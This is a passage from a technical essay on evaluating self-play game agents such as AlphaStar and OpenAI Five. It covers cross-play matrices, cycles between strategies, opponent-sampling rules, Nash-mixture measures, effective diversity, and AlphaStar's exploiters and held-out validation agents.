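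This is good evidence that the main agents weren't cycling. It is weaker evidence about how cyclic StarCraft itself is, because the main agents trained to beat the players that appear in the matrix. The exploiters are better evidence of how cyclic the game can be, because they could specialise in strategies that beat particular opponents and lose to others.

The 70% threshold also excludes some cycles that may be real. *VGC-Bench* (2025) has 11 agents play one another at competitive Pokémon, 100 games per pair, and finds a cycle among three training methods. Fictitious play, which trains against past versions, beat a variant that starts from imitation learning by 83 to 17. That variant beat double oracle, which trains against a calculated mixture of the existing agents, by 83 to 17. Double oracle then beat fictitious play by 62 to 38. AlphaStar's rule would not count this as a cycle because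 62% is below the threshold. That result is about 2.4 standard errors above even, which is fairly convincing for a single match-up but less so for one of 55. The cycle appeared when the agents trained with a single Pokémon team, and the results became more transitive as the number of teams grew.

### How AlphaStar used the matrix to choose opponents

DeepMind's payoff table also determined whom the agents played next. AlphaStar's rule is called prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP. If wᵢ is the estimated probability that the learning agent beats frozen player i, the chance of choosing i as the next opponent is

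P(i) = f(wᵢ) / Σⱼ f(wⱼ).

The usual choice of f is f(w) = (1 − w)ᵖ, which favours opponents that the agent loses to. The exponent p controls how strongly. For main agents that were struggling, and for main exploiters, DeepMind used f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of similar strength. If C4 from the earlier example were still learning, it would meet its three ancestors in these proportions:

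| Rule | C1 (C4 wins 35%) | C2 (60%) | C3 (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − w) | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| (1 − w)² | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| w(1 − w) | 34% | 35% | 31% |

Main agents played 35% of their training games in ordinary self-play and 50% against all past players under PFSP. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and forgotten players, meaning old main agents that the current one could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, those games were also self-play.

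Under the usual rule, an opponent that the agent always beats is never selected. The agent could then forget how to beat that opponent without this showing up in any training game, so the evaluators' games are necessary. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, applies the same rule to a single agent and its own saved checkpoints. Each time it saves a checkpoint, it plays dedicated evaluation games to update the win rates. It sets a new checkpoint's win rate to 50% until there are results.

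Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the choice of opponents mattered in a smaller experiment with only main agents, one map and Protoss against Protoss. They measured an Elo rating against a separate set of test agents, and the minimum win rate against all past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents in training | Test Elo | Minimum win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 69–71% |
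| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1,273 | 69–71% |
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69–71% |

By rating alone, self-play looks almost as good as the mixed method, whose 21-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of games. But on average, the self-play agent won only 46% of games against the ancestor it did worst against. An agent that had learned nothing would win 50%, because its ancestors would be identical to it. Some of the shortfall may arise because picking the lowest of several estimated win rates biases the result downward.

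The table also shows why the minimum isn't enough by itself. Playing all past players equally gave about the same minimum as the mixed method, but by far the lowest rating. An agent can avoid forgetting by learning slowly. Equal sampling did as well as PFSP on this measure, so playing past versions seems to have been enough to prevent forgetting in this experiment, without concentrating on the hardest ones. Vinyals and colleagues prefer PFSP for a different reason. An exploiter's strategy may be very effective but rare in the league, and an agent that trains against everyone equally can ignore it and still have a good average.

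Playing old versions can also waste training. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares the two approaches in a card game. With one learning algorithm, the agent that trained only against its current self won 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% of its games in three tests, against 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6% for the agent that trained against saved checkpoints. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent already knows how to punish. These tests correspond to the Elo column above, where self-play also did well, and they don't measure whether the Big 2 agent had forgotten how to beat its earlier versions.

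### OpenAI Five's quality scores

OpenAI Five's training also recorded something about forgetting, although OpenAI designed the record for choosing opponents. Berner and colleagues gave each past version i a quality score qᵢ. When the agent played a past version, the chance of choosing i was

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ).

Every ten iterations, the system added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If a past version won its game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the score fell:

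qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N · pᵢ), with η = 0.01,

where N is the number of past versions. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how often the system chooses a version. In any game against the pool, version i comes up with probability pᵢ and loses with probability wᵢ, so its score falls on average by

pᵢ · wᵢ · η / (N · pᵢ) = η · wᵢ / N.

Each score therefore falls at a speed proportional to the current agent's win rate against that version. Suppose the agent always beats one old version and wins half its games against another, and both start with the same score. After about 140 games per member of the pool, it will meet the harder version twice as often as the easier one.

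Berner and colleagues plot the resulting distribution at several points early in training. When the agent improves quickly, old versions soon have very low scores, so the distribution falls off steeply with age. A slow fall-off means that much older versions are still challenging opponents. The distribution widened over time, which they take as a sign that progress slowed after an initial period.

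A wider distribution could equally come from forgetting, because an old version also keeps its score when the agent has forgotten how to beat it. Testing the current agent and earlier checkpoints against the old versions that remain likely opponents would separate the two explanations. If the earlier checkpoints did better, the agent has forgotten something.

The scores also respond slowly. Suppose the system chooses an old version a hundred times less often than the others, and the agent suddenly starts losing every game to it. If the agent beats the rest 70% of the time, it would take about 660 games per member of the pool before the old version came up as often as they do. An equal regression against every opponent would not change the distribution, because only differences between scores affect the choice of opponent. If win rates fell from 90% to 60% across the board, for example, every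 score would drop more slowly by the same amount.

The scores also record only how the current agent does against each past version, not how past versions do against one another, so they can't reveal cycles in OpenAI Five's history.

### Language models trained by self-play

Researchers have also used self-play on games to train language models, often to improve their general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains them on two-player language games and reports that the skills carry over to other tasks. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) expands SPIRAL's three games into 336 variants and judges the results by the average score on 13 benchmarks. That average rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when the model learned from a larger model's games, and to 64.9 after its own self-play. Cycles can't distort this score because it isn't measured against opponents. But it also can't show whether the model still beats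 its earlier versions, so it is weak evidence of progress at the games themselves.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) follows a language model's game results across checkpoints. The model plays a 50-round game as either a seeker or a hider. In one set of runs it trains in three blocks, each against a frozen copy of itself from the end of the previous block, so it risks learning only how to beat its latest predecessor. In self-play, the seeker's average payoff rose from 6.8 to 17 and the hider's fell from −6.8 to −17. The two payoffs always sum to zero, so the change shows that the balance between the roles shifted, but not whether the model became stronger.

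Its other results go up and down during training. In one run, the payoff averaged over both roles was 0.35 after 100 updates and −0.95 after 125. This drop of 1.3 could be forgetting, but it could easily be noise, because each evaluation used only 20 matches per role. For the final checkpoint of a related run, the 95% interval for the seeker's payoff was −3.8 to 2.9.

Self-play between language models doesn't have to produce cycles. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer. In each round the model writes a program to defeat earlier ones, and over many rounds the programs converge towards a single general-purpose behaviour.

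*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that self-play can produce brittle skills and uneven progress, and calls for evaluation on populations of agents that can detect cycles. For a short training run, a cross-play matrix would take little compute by AlphaStar's standards. Six checkpoints make 15 pairs, so playing 200 matches per pair, split evenly between the two roles, would take 3,000 matches. The standard error on each win rate would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a large drop against an old checkpoint from noise.

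## Measuring the strength and diversity of a population

When a cross-play matrix contains cycles, it may have no best agent, but there is always a best way to mix its agents, called the Nash mixture. A player using it picks an agent at random before each game, in fixed proportions chosen so that the player at least breaks even, on average, against every agent in the matrix.

Let Aᵢⱼ be the result of agent i against agent j, positive if i tends to win, and let pᵢ be the proportion of games in which the player picks agent i. For Balduzzi and colleagues, any proportions that satisfy the following condition form a Nash mixture:

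Σᵢ pᵢ · Aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every agent j.

Linear programming can find a Nash equilibrium of the population, which is a mixture of agents that gets the best possible result against its toughest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the only solution is a third of each move. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone.

The invented checkpoints C1 to C4 are less simple. C4 beat C3 in 70% of games, C3 beat C1 in 80%, and C1 beat C4 in 65%. Their Nash mixture is:

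| | Rating (average result, in points) | Share of the Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | −8.75 | 31% |
| C2 | −2.5 | 0% |
| C3 | +7.5 | 23% |
| C4 | +3.75 | 46% |

C1 has the worst rating but gets almost a third of the mixture, because it is the only checkpoint that beats C4. C2 gets no share, even though it beats C1 in 70% of games, because the mixture beats C2 about 53% of the time. A large share for an old checkpoint is therefore a sign of forgetting.

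### Comparing two populations

Suppose one player must choose from population A and the other from population B. Each side then has its own best mixture, p for A and q for B. Relative population performance is the expected result when both sides use them:

v(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ · Mᵢⱼ · qⱼ,

where Mᵢⱼ is the result of A's agent i against B's agent j. This is the definition of Balduzzi and colleagues. Vinyals and colleagues use it too, but with win rates between 0 and 1 in the table, so an even result is 0.5 instead of 0.

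As an example, let A contain rock and paper, and let B contain rock, paper and scissors. A win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The six possible pairings add up to zero, so on average results the two populations are level. But A has nothing that beats paper, and B can take advantage of this. The table shows how some of A's mixtures do against each member of B:

| A's mixture | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst result |
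|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| All paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Half rock, half paper | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The last row shows the best A can do. With more rock, A loses more to paper, and with less rock, it loses more to scissors. B's best mixture is two thirds paper and one third scissors, which holds A to −1/3 whatever A picks. The relative population performance of A against B is therefore −1/3, or 33% as a win rate if a draw counts as half a win.

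If B gains nine more copies of rock, A's average result rises from 0 to +0.375, because A's paper player beats all ten rocks. Relative population performance stays at −1/3, because the copies give B no new mixtures. Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of results that a population's mixtures can achieve its gamescape, and they prove that adding an agent that behaves exactly like a mixture of existing ones leaves the gamescape unchanged. This matters for self-play, where a run can save hundreds of nearly identical checkpoints.

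Adding an agent that does something new can change the measure a lot. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) starts with a simpler case where B contains only scissors. A then always picks rock and scores +1. If B adds rock, A's score falls to +1/3, and if B also adds paper, it falls to the −1/3 above.

Relative population performance has two other properties that make it useful for comparing training runs. In a game where strength is transitive, it depends only on the best agent in each population. If population B can reproduce every mixture available to population A, A cannot beat B, and B does at least as well as A against any third population. Vinyals and colleagues used the measure to compare leagues with and without exploiters and different ways of choosing opponents. The league that trained with PFSP, which favours hard opponents, scored higher than the one that played all past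 players equally.

Rerun's win rate of over 98% was against only the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI could also have played the saved versions of both runs against each other, which would have shown whether any older version of OpenAI Five could beat Rerun.

Relative population performance does not measure how well a population exploits weak opponents. For example, suppose two populations each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors player, but the favoured player always wins in the first population and wins only 60% of the time in the second. When the two populations meet, the best mixture on each side breaks even. But against someone who always plays rock, the first population's paper player would do much better than the second's. Balduzzi and colleagues use a similar example to argue that finding the Nash mixture is not enough to master a game.

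Playing the Nash mixture against people is also a cautious choice. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, point out that the mixture protects against the worst case, while real opponents often play far from perfectly. In one of their test games, a strategy game with hidden information, the mixture could be far from the best choice. An agent that started by treating all opponent strategies as equally likely, and adjusted as it saw more, could do very well.

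All of this applies to games between two sides with opposite interests, such as StarCraft, or Dota 2 if each team counts as one player. For games with more players, such as Diplomacy, *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris et al., 2024) notes that computing an exact Nash equilibrium is intractable.

### Effective diversity

A population can be strong because one agent beats everybody or because several agents cover for each other's weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed effective diversity to tell these cases apart. It measures how much the agents in the Nash mixture beat one another:

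d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · max(Aᵢⱼ, 0).

The maximum keeps the wins and replaces the losses with zero. Otherwise the two would always cancel.

In rock-paper-scissors, each agent has a share of 1/3, so each of the nine ordered pairings has a weight of 1/9. Three of the nine are wins worth +1, so d = 3/9 = 1/3. If a population has one dominant agent, that agent has the whole mixture and meets only itself, for a result of 0, so d = 0. For the four checkpoints, with win rates converted to the same scale from −1 to +1, d is about 0.13. C1, C3 and C4 form a cycle, but its wins are less certain than in rock-paper-scissors.

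Balduzzi and colleagues chose this definition to avoid counting differences in play that don't affect results, or agents that only find new ways to lose. Vinyals and colleagues looked at behaviour instead, plotting the average number of each kind of unit that the league's Protoss agents built over the course of training. The mix of units changed over time, which they took as a sign of diverse strategic progress, and the exploiters tried new combinations especially quickly. Such a plot is easier to interpret for someone who knows StarCraft, but it doesn't show whether a new combination of units wins games.

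Effective diversity can change abruptly. Suppose a new agent joins the rock, paper and scissors players and wins 51% of its games against each of them. The Nash mixture then contains only the new agent, and d falls from 1/3 to 0, even though the other three still beat one another. A value near zero may therefore mean that the agents are all alike, or only that one agent is slightly better than each of the others in a varied group.

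### AlphaStar's Nash mixture during training

Vinyals and colleagues repeatedly calculated the Nash mixture of the league during training, each time including all the players that existed by then. Most of the weight fell on recent players. Player 40, for example, was in the mixture from its creation on day 20 until day 25, when newer agents had completely overtaken it.

From this they infer that the latest strategies largely dominate the earlier ones, "without much forgetting or cycling". Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that the small weights on old players suggest that the learning algorithm does not cycle or regress.

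The result is good evidence against forgetting over long periods. If no recent agent could still beat a strategy from day 10, an agent from that day would have gained weight, as C1 does in the example. But forgetting in a single agent may not show up in the mixture. If a main agent could no longer beat an old strategy but another recent player could, the old strategy might get no weight. People who played AlphaStar online faced one main agent at a time, so another agent's strengths could not make up for such a weakness.

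A chart of AlphaStar's Nash mixture over time rules out only cycles that last longer than agents usually stay in the mixture, which for player 40 was five days. Suppose a run cycles through the same styles but gets better at each one. It produces a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player, then a slightly stronger rock player, and so on. The latest three agents would always share the Nash mixture, and an older agent would drop out as soon as the run produced a better version of the same style. The chart would show most of the weight on recent players, just like AlphaStar's. The league's cross-play matrix is better evidence against shorter cycles, because it contains very few cycles among main agents alone.

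Small errors in the win rates can also change the mixture a lot. If C4 beat C1 in 51% of games instead of 35%, it would beat every other checkpoint and make up the whole mixture. At 49%, C1 would make up 32% of it. Even with 160 games per pair, chance could easily determine whether C1 has a third of the mixture or none of it. An agent entering or leaving the mixture on a particular day therefore means little by itself, and the overall trend is more reliable. Relative population performance is much steadier, because changing one win rate by two points can change it by at most two points.

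Even if the win rates were known exactly, the mixture would still depend on which agents are in the table, so Balduzzi and colleagues' warning about unseen cycles would still apply. Adding an invented agent X to the four checkpoints shows how much this can matter. X wins 70% of its games against C1, C3 and C4, but only 30% against C2.

| | Nash mixture without X | Nash mixture with X |
|---|---|---|
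| C1 | 31% | 0% |
| C2 | 0% | 40% |
| C3 | 23% | 0% |
| C4 | 46% | 40% |
| X | – | 20% |

C2 was the only checkpoint without a share, and now it has one of the two largest, even though none of the results among the original four have changed. Similarly, player 40 could return to AlphaStar's mixture if someone trained an agent that beat the newer players but lost to player 40.

Relative population performance and effective diversity also depend entirely on the agents in the table. The AlphaStar result shows that the league kept improving against its own earlier agents, but not that it could beat strategies no league agent ever tried.

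### How cycles vary with skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top standing on its tip. Height represents general strength, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, which is one reason to expect few cycles among strong agents.

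Czarnecki and colleagues base their argument on what keeps people playing a game. Players need to feel that practice helps, so general strength must matter a lot. Players also like having different styles to choose from, and styles tend to counter one another. The researchers think the choice of style matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. At the very bottom are strategies designed to lose, few of which lose to everyone.

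"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that very long cycles exist in many games of skill. In the proof, each player uses a few harmless opening moves to encode an identifying number, then looks up both players' numbers in a table that sets who should win, and plays to bring about that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single very long cycle. If each player can send n bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible, there are at least 2ⁿ such strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, and ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 at least 36,000.

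The theorem gives little information about the opponents an agent is likely to meet. A strategy that sometimes loses on purpose because it follows a table is weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to use one. They also state that the theorem does not prove that games have the spinning-top shape.

Nash clustering, used alongside experiments, groups agents by strength. It finds the Nash mixture of a set of agents, puts every agent in that mixture into the top cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. For the four checkpoints, the top cluster is C1, C3 and C4, and the next is C2. A lower cluster never beats a higher one on relative population performance. A cluster's position measures strength, and the number of agents in it measures cycling.

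To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and StarCraft II. They created about 1,000 agents for each of the smaller games by running search algorithms with different settings and random seeds, and added some agents that tried to lose. For StarCraft they used AlphaStar's agents. All nine games showed the expected shape, with the largest clusters in the middle. In Go on a 3×3 board, though, even the clusters of the best players contained more than one agent.

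Some games made for research did not fit this pattern. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide a budget of coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The clusters kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the coins.

The width of the spinning top depends partly on how researchers choose the agents. A cluster can't contain more agents than they collected at that strength, so collecting more agents of middling strength could make the middle look wider. This is a particular concern for StarCraft, where all the agents came from one league that deliberately trained some players as specialists. The evidence from the smaller games is stronger because the researchers tried to cover the range of strengths evenly.

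Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) applies Nash clustering to chess games and finds the most cycling at Elo ratings between 1300 and 1700, with similar results across years and online platforms. *JiangJun* (2023) finds a spinning-top shape in games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the online platform Play OK. These results are useful because no training algorithm produced the players.

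If the spinning-top account is right, league training may not be the only reason cycles were rare among AlphaStar's main agents. AlphaStar began by imitating fairly strong human players, so it would have started well above the skill level where cycles are most common in StarCraft. OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, so it would have had to pass through the level where cycles are most common in its own game while playing mostly against itself, and may have cycled on the way.

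Czarnecki and colleagues also note that if the agents a learner trains against include a complete Nash cluster, any new agent that beats them all must belong to a higher cluster. They tested a looser version of this idea with agents they had already created. They started each population with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the best agent in almost every experiment. In the disc game, a purely cyclic game from Balduzzi and colleagues, no population size was enough.

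### Does more diversity make a population harder to exploit?

These results suggest that a population should cover many styles, and several training methods have tried to encourage this. They build on policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which calculates the Nash mixture of the current population, trains a new agent to beat it, adds that agent to the population and repeats. Balduzzi and colleagues modified this by training each agent in the Nash mixture only against the opponents it already beats or ties with. They call this rectified Nash, and its aim is for agents to develop their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. They prove that the training objective is the same as effective diversity.

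Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash on Blotto, with 10 coins and three areas, and on a related game called differentiable Lotto. They gave each method the same number of training calls and compared the resulting populations by relative population performance. Rectified Nash beat ordinary PSRO, self-play, and training against all past agents equally over a wide range of training budgets. Self-play did worst when only its final agent counted. When all its agents counted, it still came last in Lotto but slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in Blotto. Balduzzi and colleagues also explain that rectified Nash could fail if every agent has a weakness that only one special trick exploits, because it will then produce a large collection of narrow specialists.

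Rectified Nash and several later methods try to enlarge the gamescape, the set of results that a population can achieve against the opponents in the table. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture that a population can form.

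A population can have a larger gamescape than another and still be easier to exploit. Suppose the only opponent in the table always plays rock. One population is a single agent that picks rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability. It averages 0 against rock, so its gamescape is a single point. Another population contains an agent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. Its mixtures can average anything from 0 to +1, so its gamescape is larger. But the random agent is unexploitable, while any mixture of the rock and paper agents can lose by 1/3 on average to an opponent who mixes paper and scissors.

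Yao and colleagues also suspect that rewarding unusual results could teach agents to lose on purpose, since losing to an opponent in a new way enlarges the set of results. They instead reward a new agent for acting differently from every mixture of the existing agents, regardless of the results. The new agent still has to do well against the Nash mixture, and a setting λ controls how much the difference counts. They prove that adding new ways of acting to the population never makes it easier to exploit.

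In experiments on four kinds of game, the new method generally outperformed the alternatives. One game used a payoff table for 888 AlphaStar agents and treated the choice of agent as a single move. The new method reduced exploitability by those 888 agents more than the other methods did, but the experiment didn't test StarCraft strategies missing from the table. The new method also did better than three alternatives in Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards.

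They also tried Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards to win points. With five point cards, they could calculate exploitability exactly, and their method came out ahead. With eight, the game was too large, so they had the final agents play each other instead. Pipeline PSRO in the table is a version that trains several new agents in parallel:

| Win rate of row against column | Ordinary PSRO | Rectified Nash | Pipeline PSRO | Yao and colleagues' method |
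|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PSRO | – | 61.3% | 46.9% | 42.2% |
| Rectified Nash | 38.7% | – | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| Pipeline PSRO | 53.1% | 58.8% | – | 37.0% |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 57.8% | 64.2% | 63.0% | – |

Rectified Nash, which had done best in Blotto and Lotto, lost to every other method here. This supports the claim that aiming for effective diversity does not reliably produce stronger agents. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because Yao and colleagues describe Goofspiel as strongly cyclic, so a method could win all three match-ups and still be easy to beat for an opponent trained against it. The exact calculations for the five-card game and Leduc poker are more convincing evidence about exploitability, though those games are far smaller than StarCraft.

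The dispute is mainly about which kind of diversity to encourage. When Yao and colleagues varied λ, the best value was usually above zero, so some reward for diversity helped. But the best value differed from game to game, and they leave open how to choose it for a new one.

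## Exploiters and held-out strategies

Matches within a population of agents can miss a weakness that all of them share. To find such weaknesses in AlphaStar, DeepMind trained nine of the league's twelve agents as exploiters, whose goal was to beat the others. It also tested the main agents against 17 opponents that took no part in league training.

### How the exploiters trained

Vinyals and colleagues trained all twelve agents with the same learning algorithm, starting each from a copy of the network that imitated human players. The agents differed only in whom they played, when the league froze a copy of them, and how likely they were to be reset to the imitation network. A step in the table is one decision by the agent.

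| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Itself and all frozen players | Main agents | All frozen players |
| Copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a 25% chance |

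Each agent's hardware processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, a main exploiter had about 22 hours per attempt, and a league exploiter about 11 hours between copies.

A main exploiter that has just been reset to the imitation network is much weaker than its opponents. In DeepMind's smaller experiments, the imitation network had a rating of 936 and the main agents reached 1,540. The imitation network would win about 3% of games against them under the usual Elo formula, or about 18% under the formula that uses e instead of 10, which also appears in the *Nature* version. An agent that loses nearly every game gets little information about which of its decisions helped.

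Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave struggling main exploiters an easier curriculum. While an exploiter's estimated chance of beating the current main agent is below 20%, half of its games are against older versions of the main agents. These versions are sampled by the w(1 − w) rule, so the exploiter mostly meets opponents near its own level. An exploiter that wins 2%, 10%, 30% and 50% of its games against four versions, from newest to oldest, would meet them in 3%, 16%, 37% and 44% of these games. As it improves, it meets newer versions more often, and once its estimated chance of beating the current main agent passes 20%, it plays only the current main agents.

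When the exploiter reaches the 70% threshold or runs out of time, a frozen copy of it joins the league and the exploiter restarts from the imitation network. The main agents then train against the copy and learn to counter it, so the next exploiter has to find a different strategy or play the same one better. The threshold is hard to reach because the exploiter has to beat the main agents of all three races. An exploiter whose strategy works only against the Zerg agent would not reach it, but its copy would still join the league when time ran out.

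A league exploiter has a one-in-four chance of resetting its parameters each time a copy of it is frozen, so it trains through about four copies on average before starting again. Its threshold is even harder to reach, because failing to beat a single frozen player is enough to miss it. No agent trains specifically to beat league exploiters, so their strategies can be fragile.

### What a failed exploiter shows

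Each time a main exploiter restarts, it has the same starting network and time limit but faces newer main agents. If the exploiters do worse over time, the main agents may have become harder to exploit, which is how Vinyals and colleagues interpreted the main exploiters' falling ratings. The tests of Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, use the same reasoning, except that Solly never trained against the learners that tested it.

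An exploiter's rating is an indirect measure of its success, because it comes from games against the whole league. An exploiter that beat the main agents with a trick that worked on no other agents would have a low rating. An exploiter's win rate against the main agents when it joined the league would be a better measure, but the paper shows such results only as colours in its matrix of Protoss players.

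The size of the league gives only an ambiguous indication of how often exploiters reached the 70% threshold before the time limit, because the paper does not specify whether the limit counts reused data. Reaching the threshold early would have added copies faster. The training system processed 50,000 steps per second for 44 days and used all its data twice. If the limits count every step processed, they alone would have produced about 1,000 players. The league had almost 900, which suggests that few exploiters succeeded early. If the limits count only fresh data, they account for only about 500 players, and many exploiters may have succeeded early.

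The main agents also trained against the frozen exploiters, so a decline in the exploiters' success is weaker evidence that the main agents were robust. Every main exploiter started from the same network with the same time limit, so successive exploiters probably tended to find similar strategies. A main agent that had learned to stop those strategies would defeat new exploiters even if it had other weaknesses. Training also penalized all agents for drifting far from human-like play, which kept the exploiters away from strategies that no person would try, the kind that researchers later used against Go programs.

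In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent offer a different explanation for the same decline. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss against Protoss and found that its exploiters did worse and worse against the main agent as training went on. They suggest that exploiters find it increasingly difficult to counter a strong agent when they have to search all strategies without guidance. If so, the main agent may still have weaknesses that the exploiters can no longer find.

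The rebuilt league used far less computation than DeepMind's, so its results are weaker evidence about the original. It ran for ten days at about 11,000 steps per second, a total of about 5% of the steps that one of DeepMind's main agents took in 44 days. Its exploiters' time limits were also a tenth as long as those in DeepMind's league. DeepMind's exploiters had more time to find a weakness, but its main agents also had more time to become strong.

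### Comparing leagues with and without exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much exploiters help by training three leagues on Protoss against Protoss games on one map. The first league contained only main agents, the second added main exploiters, and the third added league exploiters as well. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test agents and compared the leagues by relative population performance, the expected result when each league plays its best mixture of agents.

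| League | Test Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

DeepMind's other small experiments, which used only main agents, also had a baseline rating of 1,540. This confirms that the lowest values belong to the league without exploiters.

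Each kind of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by more than 130 points. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to an 84% win rate under the usual base-10 Elo formula, or 67% under the base-e version. Either is a large improvement, and the main agents never played the test agents during training.

But the choice of test agents may have favoured the league with league exploiters. The 57 test agents were the 17 held-out opponents, the first 20 main agents from the full Protoss league and that league's first 20 league exploiters. More than a third were therefore league exploiters. Of the three leagues being compared, only the one with league exploiters had trained its main agents against players made by the same method. The ratings don't show how much of the last 131 points came from this familiarity.

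Relative population performance is weaker evidence about the main agents because it counts the exploiters as members of the league. A league could score well because the other side can't beat one of its exploiters, even if its main agent had not improved. Only main agents played humans, so their ratings matter more for AlphaStar. The paper also doesn't identify the opposing population. That population can't have contained the whole league that scored 62%, because no population can score above 50% against one that includes all its members.

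The experiments also stopped at 10 billion steps, about 5% of a main agent's training in the full run. If the time limits were the same as in the full run, an exploiter that never reached the 70% threshold would have had time for only two complete attempts. The results therefore support the claim that exploiters help early in training, but they are weaker evidence of exploiters' value after 30 or 40 days, when Huang and colleagues' explanation would matter most. The larger leagues also had more agents learning at once, and the paper does not report whether the main-agents-only league received extra computation to compensate.

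### The 17 held-out opponents

Vinyals and colleagues call the held-out opponents validation agents. They created these agents using the strategy descriptions that also guided some of AlphaStar's training. Each description, called z, comes from a human game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. An agent training with a particular z receives extra rewards for following it.

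Vinyals and colleagues trained each validation agent without exploiters and with z fixed to one hand-picked strategy. One example was a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player attacks by building defensive cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. Another was an early switch to flying units. During the 44-day run, the main agents played 160 games against each validation agent, and the researchers counted the validation agents that a main agent beat in more than 80 games.

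The resulting graph shows the main agents beating more of the validation strategies as training continued. Its vertical axis in the *Nature* version is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", and the main text reports that the main agents did better against the validation agents over time. The caption reverses the winner and loser. It describes a steady rise in the proportion of validation agents that won more than half of their games against the main agents, which would mean that AlphaStar was getting worse.

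The main agents' improvement against the validation agents is better evidence of robustness than the exploiters' decline. No main agent trained against the validation agents, so the improvement can't come from having learned those particular opponents. The test also averages results over time for three main agents, one per race, and all three improved.

The count is a crude measure, though. Winning 81 games counts the same as winning all 160, and with 17 strategies, each one changes the score by about 6 percentage points. Chance also matters near the threshold, since a main agent that would win 45% of its games in the long run has about a 9% chance of winning more than 80 out of 160.

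The main agents could also have been familiar with the held-out strategies, even though the specialist validation agents were new to them. Both groups started from the same imitation of human games, and the main agents spent part of their training following strategies drawn from human games. The paper mentions no step that removed the 17 chosen strategies from that set. The main agents also played one another in training, so they may have faced a cannon rush from another main agent many times.

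Huang and colleagues found Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, including a cannon rush, in the replays DeepMind published of its Battle.net games. They blame AlphaStar's poor scouting, which left it unaware of what its opponent was doing. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, which also analyses the replays, lists scouting and changes of tactics among the agent's limitations. These individual games don't establish how often a cannon rush would work. DeepMind's validation agents included one that played a cannon rush, but this test did not lead DeepMind to fix the problem before AlphaStar played people.

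One possible reason is that the validation agent played the strategy badly. Huang and colleagues tried AlphaStar's method of rewarding an agent for following a build order on six strategies that their main agent rarely carried out correctly. After 400 million steps, the agents had not completed any of the six build orders in the required sequence. They tended to collect rewards for making common units and skip the units the strategy depended on. Huang and colleagues also tried a reward that stopped counting at the first mistake, with extra guidance towards the right next building or unit. With these changes, agents that had completed the rest of a build order also made its last item in 50% to 80% of cases.

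Those six strategies were among the hardest to follow, and DeepMind may have trained its validation agents for longer. The paper does not report how closely each validation agent followed its strategy or how the main agents performed against each one. AlphaStar may therefore have beaten a poor imitation of a cannon rush, or it may have lost to that validation agent and DeepMind went ahead because the overall result was good enough.

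### Giving exploiters a direction

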